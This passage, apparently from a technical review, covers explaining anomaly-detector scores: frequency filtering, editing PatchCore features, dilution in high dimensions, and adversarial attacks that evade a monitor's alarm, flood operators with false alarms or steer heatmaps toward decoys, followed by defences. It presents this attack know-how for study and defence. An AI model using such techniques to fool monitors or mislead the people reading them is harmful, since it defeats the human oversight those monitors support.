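Higher powers give less weight to many tiny differences, so the losses are smaller. PatchCore also lost accuracy, even though it compares deep features and scores only the most unusual patch. Its F1 fell most on the toothbrush, from 0.89 to 0.64, possibly because the smoothing weakened thin bent bristles until the feature extractor no longer responded to them. A blur could also hide very fine defects, but on these products it lowered F1 by at most 0.01 on average.

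This is the best available example of an attribution leading to a repair. The frequency view correctly predicted which change in the images would hurt the detector, and removing the suspect frequencies largely fixed the problem. The prediction was trustworthy from the start because decomposing a squared pixel distance involves very little approximation.

### Editing PatchCore's features

Blurring works when the unwanted signal has its own frequency band, but glare and harmless changes in an object's position share frequencies with other signals. De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026) try to separate such signals inside PatchCore in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*.

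For each image patch, the method takes the difference between its features and those of the nearest stored patch. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each input with only a few of its units, breaks this difference into at most four of 64 learned components. A multimodal language model then looks at patches that activate a component strongly and at similar patches that don't, and labels the component "anomaly", "distractor" or "uncertain". The method removes the distractor components, amplifies the anomaly components, and scores the edited patches with the unchanged PatchCore.

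On average, the language model labeled 41 of the 64 components as distractors and 22 as anomalies. One distractor was glare on a shiny can, and deleting it lowered the score of a normal image by 29%. The table compares the average AUROC before and after editing.

| Test images | PatchCore | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| 40 categories, original images | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| The same, with artificial blur, noise and lighting changes | 80.7% | 82.1% |
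| Three categories, original images | 87.5% | 90.6% |
| The same three, photographed under new conditions | 60.7% | 66.0% |

Editing the same numbers of randomly chosen components lowered the average on the 40 categories to 85.5%, so the choice of components matters. Using the labels also worked better than a statistical rule that sorted components by how well they separated normal from abnormal calibration images. Under the new photographic conditions, that rule reduced the AUROC to 56.4%, below the unedited detector.

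This repair is promising but partial. Performance on circuit boards photographed under new conditions improved from 39% to 52%, which is still only chance level. The average also fell slightly on one of the four benchmarks that make up the 40 categories. The method needs some abnormal images to learn from, typically about ten per category, and the labels are guesses that can't be checked against ground truth. Editing can only reweight what the feature extractor computes, so it can't help detect a defect that the features don't capture.

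### Unfaithful heatmap or flawed detector?

When an operator sees relevance on sound wood, the detector may be responding to the grain, the explanation may have put the relevance in the wrong place, or the grain may be abnormal in a way the operator can't see. A mask of the true defect would show that the heatmap missed it, but not why.

The Clever Hans scores have the same ambiguity. The highest scores belong to the deep detector, whose heatmaps are the least certain. The autoencoder's residual maps treat the reconstruction as fixed, which can shift relevance from a faulty variable to a healthy one. Only the kernel density decomposition is shallow enough that a mismatch can be attributed mainly to the detector. Researchers face the reverse problem when they use masks to compare explanation methods, because the detector's errors can count against the explanation. Tritscher and colleagues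 therefore look for highly accurate detectors. They are also wary of the 2020 detectors, which were accurate but relied on the wrong features. *Feature salience* (2026) proposes another possible cause of mismatches, arguing that explanations follow how salient a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task.

To tell whether the heatmap is unfaithful or the score itself depends on the wrong variables, an engineer has to change the image and see how the score changes. For example, a damaged board might have a score of 10, with a heatmap that assigns 8 to the grain and 2 to the hole. If the heatmap is unfaithful, the true contributions might be 1 from the grain and 9 from the hole.

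| Change to the image | Score if the heatmap is faithful | Score if it is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth away the grain | 2 | 9 |
| Fill in the hole | 8 | 1 |

An operator without a mask can still run the half of the test that smooths the grain, because it doesn't require knowing where the defect is. Replacing the grain with grain from another sound board would be a mistake, because every board's grain adds 8 in this example. The score would stay at 10, and a faithful heatmap would appear to fail. For detectors that compare pixels with templates, deleting the differences directly avoids this problem. With a deep detector, the edit itself may register as abnormal, and the engineer can check for this by making the same edit to several normal images and measuring how much their scores change.

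The edit tests the detector's reliance on grain for one board, not in general. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* traces much of the conflict between faithfulness tests to such differences in what an explanation is meant to show and which comparisons can test it. To test the general claim, the engineer can also explain the scores of sound boards. If grain receives the same 8 on those boards, its contribution is constant and will cause trouble only when conditions change. If it receives more on damaged boards, the detector is using grain to distinguish them from sound ones.

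Some tests of the detector don't need a heatmap. Anthony and colleagues changed only the colour of a mark, and Kauffmann and colleagues changed only the resizing. If a change that should not matter alters the scores, the detector is at fault, regardless of the explanation. These tests also cover abnormalities that the detector never flags. However, someone has to think of the right change to test, and even a doubtful heatmap can help with that.

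Sometimes neither smoothing the marked area nor repairing the visible defect lowers the score much. The cause may then be spread thinly over the whole image, like the noise in D2Neighbors, so that no local edit removes it. In that case, filtering the whole image one frequency band at a time is a better experiment.

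## What happens when inputs have thousands of variables

Noise too faint to see made up a sizeable part of D2Neighbors' scores because it affected every pixel. Small contributions like these matter more as the number of variables grows. Many ordinary variables together outweigh the abnormal one (dilution), and all the templates end up about equally far from the input (concentration of distances).

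### Dilution

Suppose that normal data consist of independent variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the monitor's only template is one training point. Two normal values differ by chance, and their squared difference averages 2. If one variable of a new input differs from the template by 10, it contributes 100 to the squared distance. With $d$ variables, its share is about

$$\frac{100}{100 + 2(d-1)}$$

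The table also gives the rough size of the largest ordinary term. The last column shows how far the abnormal variable raises the score, in standard deviations of normal scores.

| Variables | Abnormal variable's share | Largest ordinary term | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 5 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 22 | 1.3 |
| 150,528 | 0.03% | 41 | 0.1 |

The last row corresponds to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The abnormal variable still ranks first, contributing 100 against 41 for the highest-ranked ordinary variable. A variable that differs by 6 contributes only 36, and on average about three ordinary variables outrank it.

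The attribution is faithful, because 99.97% of the score comes from ordinary variables. But the abnormal variable barely affects whether the monitor flags the image. A threshold that passes 99% of normal images would be about 303,300, while an average normal image scores 301,056. An image that just reaches the threshold therefore exceeds the average by only 0.7% of its total relevance.

A high rank is also weak evidence that a variable is abnormal. Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, calculate that with 1,000 independent, normally distributed variables, only 6.7% of ordinary points lie within three standard deviations of the mean in every variable. Most ordinary inputs therefore have at least one variable that looks extreme by itself.

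### Concentration of distances

Adding variables also makes distances more alike. *CFOF* (2019) explains that the typical length of a random vector grows with the square root of the number of variables, while the variance of that length levels off. For the independent variables above, two points are typically 4.4 apart with 10 variables and 549 apart with 150,528, with a standard deviation of about 1 in both cases. With 10 variables, the farthest of 1,000 templates is several times as far from a new input as the nearest, but with 150,528 it is only about 1% farther.

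*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* uses this to argue that a kernel density detector ends up measuring the distance to the average training image. With $N$ training points and scaled squared distances $d_j = \|x-u_j\|^2/2\sigma^2$, the score is the negative logarithm of the average of $\exp(-d_j)$. The derivation separates each distance into the average distance $\bar d$ and a deviation from it:

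$$o(x) = \bar d - \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \exp\big(-(d_j - \bar d)\big)\Big)$$

If the deviations are small, $\exp(-t)$ is close to $1 - t$. The deviations average zero, so the expression inside the logarithm is close to 1 and the logarithm nearly vanishes. That leaves $o(x) \approx \bar d$. The average squared distance to a set of points equals the squared distance to their mean $\bar x$ plus their variance, so

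$$o(x) \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big(\|x - \bar x\|^2 + \sum_i s_i^2\Big)$$

where $s_i^2$ is the variance of variable $i$ in the training data. The variance term is the same for every input, so the detector ranks inputs by their distance from the mean.

The same approximation gives the attribution. Every template now has a share of about $1/N$, and DTD assigns variable $i$

$$R_i \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big((x_i - \bar x_i)^2 + s_i^2\Big)$$

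A pixel therefore receives relevance both for differing from the average and for varying among normal inputs. Suppose each pixel of a wooden board is either light (0) or dark (10), equally often, depending on where the grain runs. The average board is a uniform 5, so every pixel of a real undamaged board differs from the average by 5, and each pixel's variance is 25. Without the factor $1/2\sigma^2$, each of these pixels receives $25 + 25 = 50$. A pixel inside a very dark hole, with a value of 15, receives $100 + 25 = 125$. If the hole covers 1% of the board, it gets only 2.5% of the relevance.

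The paper's heatmaps fit this account, since the wood stripes receive more relevance than the holes. But the heatmaps would look much the same if the detector compared the board with a single undamaged board. The grain of two boards rarely lines up, so grain pixels would still receive a relevance of 50 on average.

Concentration is also not enough for the derivation, because it makes distances similar in proportion, while the exponential depends on their absolute differences. In the example with 150,528 variables, the squared distances from an input to the templates have a standard deviation of about 950. With a bandwidth equal to the typical distance of 549, the scaled deviations are about 0.002, so the approximation is very accurate. However, the researchers chose the bandwidth that made held-out normal images most likely, which for these independent variables is about 1.4. The scaled deviations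 are then in the hundreds, and the nearest template receives nearly all the relevance.

A detector approaches the distance to the mean only if its bandwidth is wide enough. D2Neighbors is more likely to do so, because its soft minimum averages over roughly a quarter of the training set. The one-class SVMs that Kauffmann and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 patches, with 147 variables each, did not come close, since ranking pixels by their difference from the mean worked clearly worse than ranking them with DTD.

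High dimension can also affect which templates matter. Zimek and colleagues describe "hubs", points that become near neighbours of a great many others. If some templates are hubs, the attributions for very different inputs will depend on the same few comparisons. Hubs don't appear in all high-dimensional data.

### Why real data are often easier

Independent variables are close to a worst case. Neighbouring pixels depend on one another, so real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (2024) argues that most of the difficulties depend on this intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of features needed to describe how the data vary, rather than on the number of variables. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) points out that nearest-neighbour classifiers would be reduced to guessing if distances concentrated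 fully, yet they remain reasonably accurate on high-dimensional data. It suggests that low intrinsic dimension may be the reason.

Low intrinsic dimension also reduces dilution. Suppose a fixed camera photographs identical parts and only the overall brightness varies, so all 150,528 variables rise and fall together. One of 1,000 training images will probably match a new image's brightness to within 0.01. The ordinary variables then add about 15 in total to the squared distance, while a single variable that is off by 10 adds 100, which is 87% of the squared distance instead of 0.03%.

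This advantage is easily lost. If the camera adds independent noise with a standard deviation of only 0.05 to every variable, the noise contributes about 750 and the share falls below 12%. Grain is harder to handle than noise because it can run anywhere, and even a large collection of boards may contain no close match. *DOD* (2025) reports that classical distance measures still degrade severely when variables far outnumber observations.

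The effect of extra variables depends mostly on whether they carry information about the abnormality. *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data* (2012), also by Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel, treats distance concentration and irrelevant variables as separate problems. In their tutorial, Zimek and colleagues conclude that concentration "per se is not the main problem". They placed an outlier two standard deviations from the mean in every variable, and it became more distinct as they added variables. By the measure in the table, this outlier would raise the score by about 4 standard deviations with 10 variables and 39 with 1,000. When only some of 100 variables were abnormal, the irrelevant ones could hide the outlier.

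Some tests of high-dimensional detectors don't measure dilution. For example, *Forte* (2024) includes a test with up to about 200 variables in which the outliers are shifted by 3 in every variable, so adding variables should make the task easier.

### Scoring small patches

Dividing an image into patches gives each distance fewer variables. In the method of Kauffmann and colleagues, a one-class SVM scores every patch separately, and the image's score is the sum:

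$$O = \sum_t o_t$$

The root for this layer is the point where all patch scores are zero, so each patch receives its own score as relevance, $R_t = o_t$. The patch then passes this relevance to its templates and then to its pixels, as before. Because the patches overlap, a pixel's final relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the patches that contain it.

In the independent-noise example, a variable that is off by 10 would account for about a quarter of the squared distance within a colour patch of 7 by 7 pixels. But adding up the patches includes the rest of the background again. If every patch had to be compared with the same training image at the same position, the sum would be the whole-image distance with most pixels counted 49 times, and the variable's share would fall back to about 0.03%.

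The benefit comes from matching each patch to templates separately. A piece of grain can match a stored piece from a different board or a different place on the same board, so ordinary texture adds little to the score. When Kauffmann and colleagues trained detectors on patches of a single image, the heatmaps mostly did not highlight repeated grid lines, wood lines or parking lot lines.

Patch size determines which abnormalities the detector can find. A perfectly printed label in the wrong place may consist entirely of normal patches, and then neither the score nor the heatmap will reveal it. Defects near the edges of the image also receive less relevance, because pixels there belong to fewer patches. A corner pixel belongs to only one 7 by 7 patch, while a pixel in the middle belongs to 49. Dividing each pixel's relevance by its number of patches would correct this, but the relevances would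 no longer add up to the score.

PatchCore scores an image by its worst patch instead of summing over all patches, so the other patches receive no attribution. This seems to help when noise covers the whole image. Kauffmann and colleagues found that after the change in resizing, D2Neighbors' F1-score on wood fell from 0.93 to 0.67, while PatchCore's fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. PatchCore also compares deep features instead of pixels, so using the maximum may not fully explain the difference.

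The maximum can't combine weak evidence from many patches. Suppose an image has 1,000 independent patch scores with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and a slight haze adds 0.02 to each. The sum rises by 20, more than six times its standard deviation. The largest patch score rises by only 0.02, well within its normal variation. A monitor meant to catch both haze and scratches could compute both the sum and the maximum and explain them separately.

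### Features, groups and higher powers

Deep features can reduce dilution because a trained network discards much of the variation in its input. But *Forte* points out that distances also concentrate in high-dimensional learned representations. Compressing the features first doesn't fully solve this, since *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) notes that the curse of dimensionality then affects the compression step. The attribution also has to pass back through the network, where the Taylor argument no longer guarantees that it is faithful, so an engineer may get a better score but have less confidence in the heatmap.

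Variables can be grouped by adding up the relevance within each region, frequency band or other group, which changes how the attribution is presented but not the total relevance or the detector. Suppose a defect shifts 400 of the 150,528 variables by 2 each. Each affected variable receives about 6 on average, which doesn't stand out because ordinary variables can receive up to 41. Together, the 400 variables receive about 2,400. An ordinary group of that size receives 800 on average, with a standard deviation of 57, so the defective group stands out clearly. It accounts for only 0.8% of the score, however, and a group that covers just part of the defect would stand out less.

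*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) attributes a classifier's outputs to patterns from a dictionary instead of to pixels. The researchers tested this on classifiers that had learned to rely on misleading marks in their training images. They removed the most suspicious patterns from those images and retrained the classifiers. For three kinds of mark, accuracy peaked after they had removed 2.8%, 5.8% and 1.0% of the patterns, compared with 7.5%, 9.6% and 5.7% of the pixels when they used LRP's pixel heatmaps. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because one pattern can cover many pixels.

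In *Multiscale Feature Attribution for Outliers*, Shen and Melchior (2023) propose an occlusion method for outliers that works at several scales, because the size of the abnormal feature isn't known in advance. They found that it gave much more interpretable results on unusual galaxy spectra than other attribution methods did, though an interpretable result may still be unfaithful.

The groups of variables should be fixed before anyone looks at the input. Searching for the best group takes a lot of computation because, as *PARs* (2023) notes, the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of variables. The search is also misleading because, as Zimek and colleagues warn, any point will look like an outlier in at least one combination of variables if there are enough to choose from.

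Raising each variable's difference to a higher power increases the share of a variable that is far off, but it also changes the detector itself. With 150,528 variables, the share of a variable that is off by 10 is 0.006% at power 1, 0.03% at power 2, 0.55% at power 4 and 28% at power 8. Raising the whole Euclidean distance to a power, as some one-class SVM kernels do, leaves the shares for a given template unchanged. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* mentions proposals to counter concentration with fractional powers, but powers below 1 would make dilution worse.

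The D2Neighbors experiments show that a higher power can help or hurt. In the photographs of capsules, the rough surface underneath had produced noise all over the image. After the resizing change, the F1-score on capsules rose from 0.45 at power 1 to 0.73 at power 2 and 0.88 at power 4. On toothbrushes, it fell from 0.87 to 0.85 and then 0.75. An adversary could also exploit a high power by spreading a change across many variables, so that each changes only slightly.

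### Measuring attributions as the number of variables grows

There is little direct evidence of how the number of variables affects DTD. Kauffmann and colleagues tested DTD on patches with 147 variables and on pairs of digit panels with 1,568, but those experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect. Studies of other explanation methods have deliberately varied the number of variables.

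*Why Are You Weird?* (2021) explains an isolation forest, a detector that measures how easily random splits separate a point from the rest. Its experiments use synthetic data and vary the number of variables and the fraction that are abnormal. They measure each explanation's root-mean-square error against the true one, after scaling explanations to add up to 1. This error is hard to compare between inputs with different numbers of variables. If one variable is abnormal and an explanation gives every variable the same relevance, the error is 0.30 with 10 variables but 0.03 with 1,000, although the explanation is equally uninformative. The rank of the abnormal variable would be a better measure.

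*Outlier Explanation via Sum-Product Networks* (2022) uses a harder test, in which each synthetic outlier is abnormal in a known combination of two to five variables but looks normal if any of them is left out. The explanation must recover exactly that combination.

Distance-based detectors may miss outliers that are abnormal only in how their variables combine, leaving DTD with nothing to explain. For example, the bright image with few edges is at $(4,0)$, and the templates are at $(0,0)$ and $(4,4)$. If thousands of irrelevant variables are added, chance differences in those variables determine which template is nearer. The image's brightness and edges contribute 16 to the squared distance in either case. For a normal dark image at $(0,0)$, they contribute 0 if the dark template is nearer and 32 if the bright one is, which also averages 16. The two relevant variables therefore receive the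 same average relevance in both images, and neither the score nor the heatmap reliably reveals the abnormal combination.

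## What happens when an adversary chooses the input

Ordinary variation can dilute an attribution by accident. An adversary can add variation on purpose, and can choose where to put it. Three aims matter for a monitor:

- Avoiding the alarm. The adversary makes an abnormal input look normal. Without an alarm there is nothing to explain, so an attribution can't help.
- Misdirecting the operator. The adversary accepts the alarm but draws the operator's attention to the wrong variables.
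- Wearing the operator out. The adversary triggers alarms on harmless inputs until the operator stops checking them carefully or raises the threshold.

Most experiments assume an attacker who knows the monitor completely but can change each pixel value only slightly, usually by at most 8/255 of the full range. This limit suits an attacker who tampers with a camera feed and wants to escape notice. An attacker who submits their own inputs is not bound by it and can cause false alarms by sending noise. The false-alarm guarantee based on held-out normal images doesn't cover any of these inputs, because they come from a different distribution.

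### Attacks on the alarm itself

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that should slow down in fog. An adversary who makes the foggy image look normal to the monitor keeps the car from slowing down. The paper tests seven detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, against changes of up to 8/255. The table gives AUROC for three of the detectors, averaged over six sets of abnormal images.

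| Detector | No attack | Abnormal images made to look normal | Normal images made to look abnormal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 96.7% | 64.6% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| HALO | 91.1% | 79.6% | 77.8% | 61.8% |

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of abnormal images. It works very well without an attack, but under attack its AUROC is 1%, which means that attacked images almost always look more normal than real normal ones. ATOM's training includes attacks on abnormal images only, and an adversary can still easily cause false alarms. HALO's training includes attacks on both normal and abnormal images. It lowers AUROC by about five points when nobody attacks, and it requires retraining the classifier.

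ROSS, the method in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026), protects monitors without retraining. It adds random noise to 25 copies of the input, takes their median score, and rewards confident inputs whose scores vary little. The paper applies ROSS to fDBD, a detector that estimates how close an input's features lie to the boundaries between classes. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 8/255, ROSS raised fDBD's AUROC from 17.9% to 58.8% against attacks that disguised abnormal images as normal, and from 35.5% to 59.1% against attacks that made normal images trigger false alarms. With changes of 2/255, it reached 81% against both.

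These are large improvements, but 59% is not far above chance. On CIFAR-100, every version of ROSS fell below 45% at 8/255. The attacks followed the gradient of the underlying score, so an adversary who plans for the smoothing may do better. An earlier defence, PRO, searches near each input for the point with the lowest confidence. On CIFAR-100 at 4/255, it lowered fDBD's AUROC from 30.4% to 28.4%, making it slightly easier to evade.

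An adversary with full knowledge can therefore still evade most of these monitors. Attributions come in only when the alarm stays on.

### How far a small change can move a distance-based attribution

For the simplest distance score, there is a firm limit. Suppose the monitor has one template $u$ and its score is the squared distance $r^2$ to that template. With $\delta_i = x_i - u_i$, variable $i$ has relevance $\delta_i^2$. The adversary adds $\eta_i$ to each variable, and the whole change has length $e$. The relevances then change in total by

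$$\sum_i \big|(\delta_i + \eta_i)^2 - \delta_i^2\big| \;\leq\; 2\sum_i |\delta_i||\eta_i| + \sum_i \eta_i^2 \;\leq\; 2re + e^2 = e(2r + e)$$

The last inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. As a fraction of the score $r^2$, the limit is about $2e/r$ when $e$ is small compared with $r$. For an input at distance 10, a change of length 1 can move at most 21 units of relevance, which is 21% of its score of 100. At distance 100, the same change can move at most 201 units out of 10,000, or about 2%.

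Far outliers have stable attributions because their relevance comes from large differences from the template, which a small change alters very little in proportion. The adversary can cause the largest change in relevance only by moving the input directly away from the template. Even this change isn't misleading, because it raises every relevance by the same factor and leaves each share of the total the same.

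The alarm is similarly protected against an adversary who tries to lower the score. If an input is at distance $r$ from the template, a change of length $e$ can't bring it closer than $r - e$, so the score stays at or above $(r-e)^2$ as long as $e$ is less than $r$. The same bound holds when $r$ is the distance to the nearest of many templates, since that distance can't change by more than $e$ either.

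The attribution is less secure when there are many templates, because a small change to the input can switch which template is nearest. Replacing the nearest template with another at distance $D$ from it changes the differences as much as moving the input by $D$, so the relevances can change by up to $D(2r + D)$. The dark template at $(0,0)$ and the bright one at $(4,4)$ are 5.7 apart. For an outlier 100 away from both, a switch between them can move at most 12% of the score. For the bright image with few edges, which is only 4 away from both, a switch moves the entire score from brightness to edges.

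This protection therefore depends on how far the input is from the templates relative to the spacing between them. With thousands of independent variables, templates lie about as far from one another as from a new input, and near-ties are common, so the protection mostly disappears.

The soft minimum that Kauffmann and colleagues use makes the switch gradual. For two templates, the log ratio of their shares changes by at most $eD/\sigma^2$. With a wide bandwidth $\sigma$, a small change to the input hardly affects the shares, but with a narrow one the switch is almost as abrupt as before.

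### Spreading small changes over an image

The limit depends on the length of the whole change, which can be considerable when many values each change slightly. In one example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, matches its only template except in a patch of 1,200 values, each off by 0.5. The patch has a relevance of $1{,}200 \times 0.25 = 300$, which is the whole score. An adversary then shifts every value in the image slightly, up or down at random.

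| Change per value | Relevance added | Share of the new total | Relevance of one altered background value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 | 3% | 0.00006 |
| 4/255 | 37 | 11% | 0.0002 |
| 8/255 | 148 | 33% | 0.001 |

Changes of 8/255 have a combined length of 12.2, and the image is only 17.3 from the template. The general limit allows a shift of 570, more than the original score, so it rules out very little. The actual effect is much smaller because the adversary is not allowed to concentrate the change where it would do the most damage.

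Nearly a third of the relevance now lies outside the defect. But each altered background value still has about 250 times less relevance than a value in the patch, and a background region as large as the patch gains only 1.2, so the heatmap looks almost the same. The attack would mislead an operator who reads only a summary, such as the percentage of relevance inside the suspicious area.

The adversary can change the score more when the background already differs from the template. Suppose wood grain makes every background value differ from the template by 0.1. The background then contributes 1,493 of the total score of 1,793. Shifting each background value by 8/255 away from the template raises the total to 2,877 and reduces the patch's share from 17% to 10%. A shift of the same size towards the template lowers the total to 1,003. If the threshold lies between 1,003 and 1,793, this stops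 the alarm even though the adversary has not changed the defect.

The adversary needs a large local change to create a misleading bright spot on the heatmap. A sticker that puts 2,400 values off by 0.5 each receives a relevance of 600, twice that of the real defect. The heatmap is faithful, since the score does depend mostly on the sticker, but the operator may remove the sticker and look no further. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) describes a related attack, called a "red herring", in which the explanation distracts the analyst from the attack itself. Unlike the sticker, that attack requires a model the adversary has already tampered with. No improvement to DTD would prevent the sticker attack. To find the real defect, the operator would have to repair the most relevant region and score the image again.

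### Heatmaps computed through a deep network

In deep networks, an adversary may not need a visible decoy. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for images that look the same as the original and receive the same label but have a very different heatmap. They attacked the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs. In one case, they moved the heatmap's emphasis from a truck to a cloud above it.

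They also attacked DTD on 100 photographs to show that the attack works on methods that don't rely directly on gradients. Of the four methods, integrated gradients was the hardest to manipulate.

Some of the heatmaps' instability occurs without an adversary. In one experiment, changing every value by 8/255, up or down at random, left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most relevant pixels in the top 1,000 for each of the three main methods. This figure overstates the visible change, because the heatmaps kept much the same overall shape. Any study of attacks needs a comparison with random changes, or it would count the effect of ordinary noise as the adversary's success.

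Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered photographs so that their heatmaps matched a target chosen in advance. They could give a photograph of a dog the heatmap of a cat, or a heatmap that spelled out a sentence. The manipulation worked on all six explanation methods they tested, using 100 photographs and the VGG-16 network. The predicted labels stayed the same and the output probabilities hardly changed.

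LRP was one of the six methods, and it used the $z^+$-rule with the $z^{\mathcal B}$-rule for the pixels, both of which DTD derives. $z^+$ heatmaps tend to ignore the deeper layers, but this evidently gives no protection, because the heatmaps still depend on activations in the lower layers, which the adversary can change by altering the image.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the problem by curvature. The inputs with the same output as $x$ form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An adversary who wants to keep the output constant moves along this surface, so the gradient's direction $n$ can change quickly only if the surface bends sharply. For networks with smooth units, they prove that

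$$\|n(x) - n(x')\| \leq |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(x, x') \leq \beta C\, d(x, x')$$

Here $d$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature, and $C$ depends on the weights. The parameter $\beta$ controls how closely the smooth unit, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x})$, approximates a ReLU.

The same geometry explains why explanations of far outliers are stable under a squared distance. All inputs at distance $r$ from a template form a sphere with curvature $1/r$. Moving a length $e$ along it turns the gradient's direction by at most $e/r$, and the shares of relevance, which are the squared components of that direction, shift by at most $2e/r$ in total. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges. As $\beta$ grows and the smooth units approach ReLUs, the limit on curvature grows without bound.

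Ghorbani and colleagues also argue that gradients are easier to manipulate when the input has more variables. If an adversary shifts each input of a single smooth unit $g(w^\top x)$ by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the gradient changes in proportion to $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. For a weight vector of length 1 with equal entries, that sum is $\sqrt{d}$, which is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The larger image is therefore about seven times as sensitive. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 images resisted attack better than ImageNet photographs. But a single unit would only make the whole heatmap brighter or dimmer, so the adversary needs several units that respond differently to change its pattern.

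None of this proves a limit for DTD in a deep network. The theorem covers only gradients, and Dombrowski and colleagues left the theory for propagation rules to later work. For a monitor that measures distances between features, the limit $e(2r+e)$ does apply to the relevance of the features, but $e$ is then how far the features move, and a tiny change to the pixels can move them a long way. The backward pass from the features to the pixels can add more instability.

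The adversary may not need to know the network's internals either. *eXIAA* (2025) presents an attack on explanations that works without access to them. Images may also be unusually easy to attack. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) points out that many security features are binary, so an adversary can't change them by less than 1. If a detector represents comments as lists of zeros and ones, every word the adversary adds or removes is visible in the text.

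### Defences and what they cost

To resist manipulation, Dombrowski and colleagues replace the ReLUs with smooth units, with $\beta$ around 1, when they compute the explanation, but leave the network that makes the decision unchanged. This largely recovered the original heatmaps, including LRP's, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed version were less successful. However, the explanation is then of a slightly different network from the one that raised the alarm. A monitor's relevances would add up to the smoothed network's score, so an engineer should compare that score with the original network's.

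Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, explain many noisy copies of the input. For each pixel they keep roughly the median relevance and a confidence interval. The interval needs few samples because each one has an even chance of falling above or below the true median. Ten samples all fall on the same side with a probability of 0.2%, so the range from the smallest to the largest is a 99.8% interval. On an image whose LRP heatmap an attacker had manipulated, the method recovered a plausible heatmap. It also helped against attackers who knew about the method.

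Adding noise to a monitor's input also raises the anomaly score, because noise is itself a departure from normal data. In the image with the patch, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would add about 1,500 to a score of 300. The patch's pixels would still stand out individually, but the relevances would add up to a much higher score than the one that triggered the alarm. A pixel-distance score is also already smooth, so this defence helps it less than it helps a deep network's score.

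Another option is to train the network to give more stable explanations. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, fine-tune it to give nearly the same output when an input changes in a direction at right angles to its explanation. On small pictures of clothing, the pixel rankings before and after the strongest attack had a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.54 for a network that only had smooth units. Classification accuracy was 87.0% in that setting and 88.4% in the mildest one. Fine-tuning a monitor this way changes its features, so the engineer has to recompute the templates and the threshold.

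*Respect the model* (2024) instead proposes a different explanation method and reports that its heatmaps changed less than those of other methods under Dombrowski-type attacks. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, describe the simpler defence of averaging the heatmaps of several methods. Manipulating one method may leave the others intact, but an adversary who knows which methods the operator averages could attack them together.

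Comparing these defences requires a measure of stability. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual measures count the network's own fragility as a fault in the explanation. If the network processes two similar-looking images very differently, their heatmaps should differ. Ghorbani and colleagues had made the same point about their own attacks, since each image's gradient can be correct.

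Kiourti and colleagues therefore compare only inputs that look similar and also produce similar outputs. They train a small generator for each image to produce such inputs, then average the distance between the heatmaps. They tested eight explanation methods, including LRP, on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. Their measure ranked the methods in the same order for well-trained and badly trained networks, which an older sensitivity measure did not. However, an average over generated inputs is weak evidence about the worst input an adversary could find. Two outputs can also agree for different reasons, in which case different heatmaps would be correct.

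Stability can also conflict with faithfulness, since a heatmap that never changed would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. In the same tests, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity score.

### An experiment on anomaly scores

The attacks on DTD and LRP described above all targeted classifiers, and no published study appears to have attacked DTD's attributions of an anomaly score. The classifier results may not carry over directly, because the adversary's task is different. An attack on a classifier's heatmap usually keeps the output nearly constant. An adversary who accepts the alarm has more freedom, because the score can change as long as it stays above the threshold.

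A direct test could use photographs of damaged products with marked defects, and two one-class SVMs trained on the same normal images. One would compare pixels and the other would compare features from a deep network, so that any difference in stability comes mainly from the network. The test would then have five steps:

1. Select damaged images that both detectors flag and whose heatmaps mark the defect.
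2. Limit changes to 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255 per value, and require the alarm to stay on. In one version the score must also stay within 1% of its original value, and in the other it may rise.
3. Within these limits, search for the change that moves the most relevance away from the defect, and compare it with random changes of the same size.
4. Measure the share of relevance on the defect before and after. Also measure how many of the top $k$ percent of pixels stay the same, as *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) does for LRP.
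5. Digitally repair the defect in the original image and in the attacked one, and record how far each score falls.

As with the stained and damaged boards, the repair in the last step shows whether the explanation or the detector is at fault. If the defect has lost most of its relevance but repairing it lowers the score as much as before, the attack has distorted only the heatmap. If the repair lowers the score much less, the attack has changed what the score depends on.

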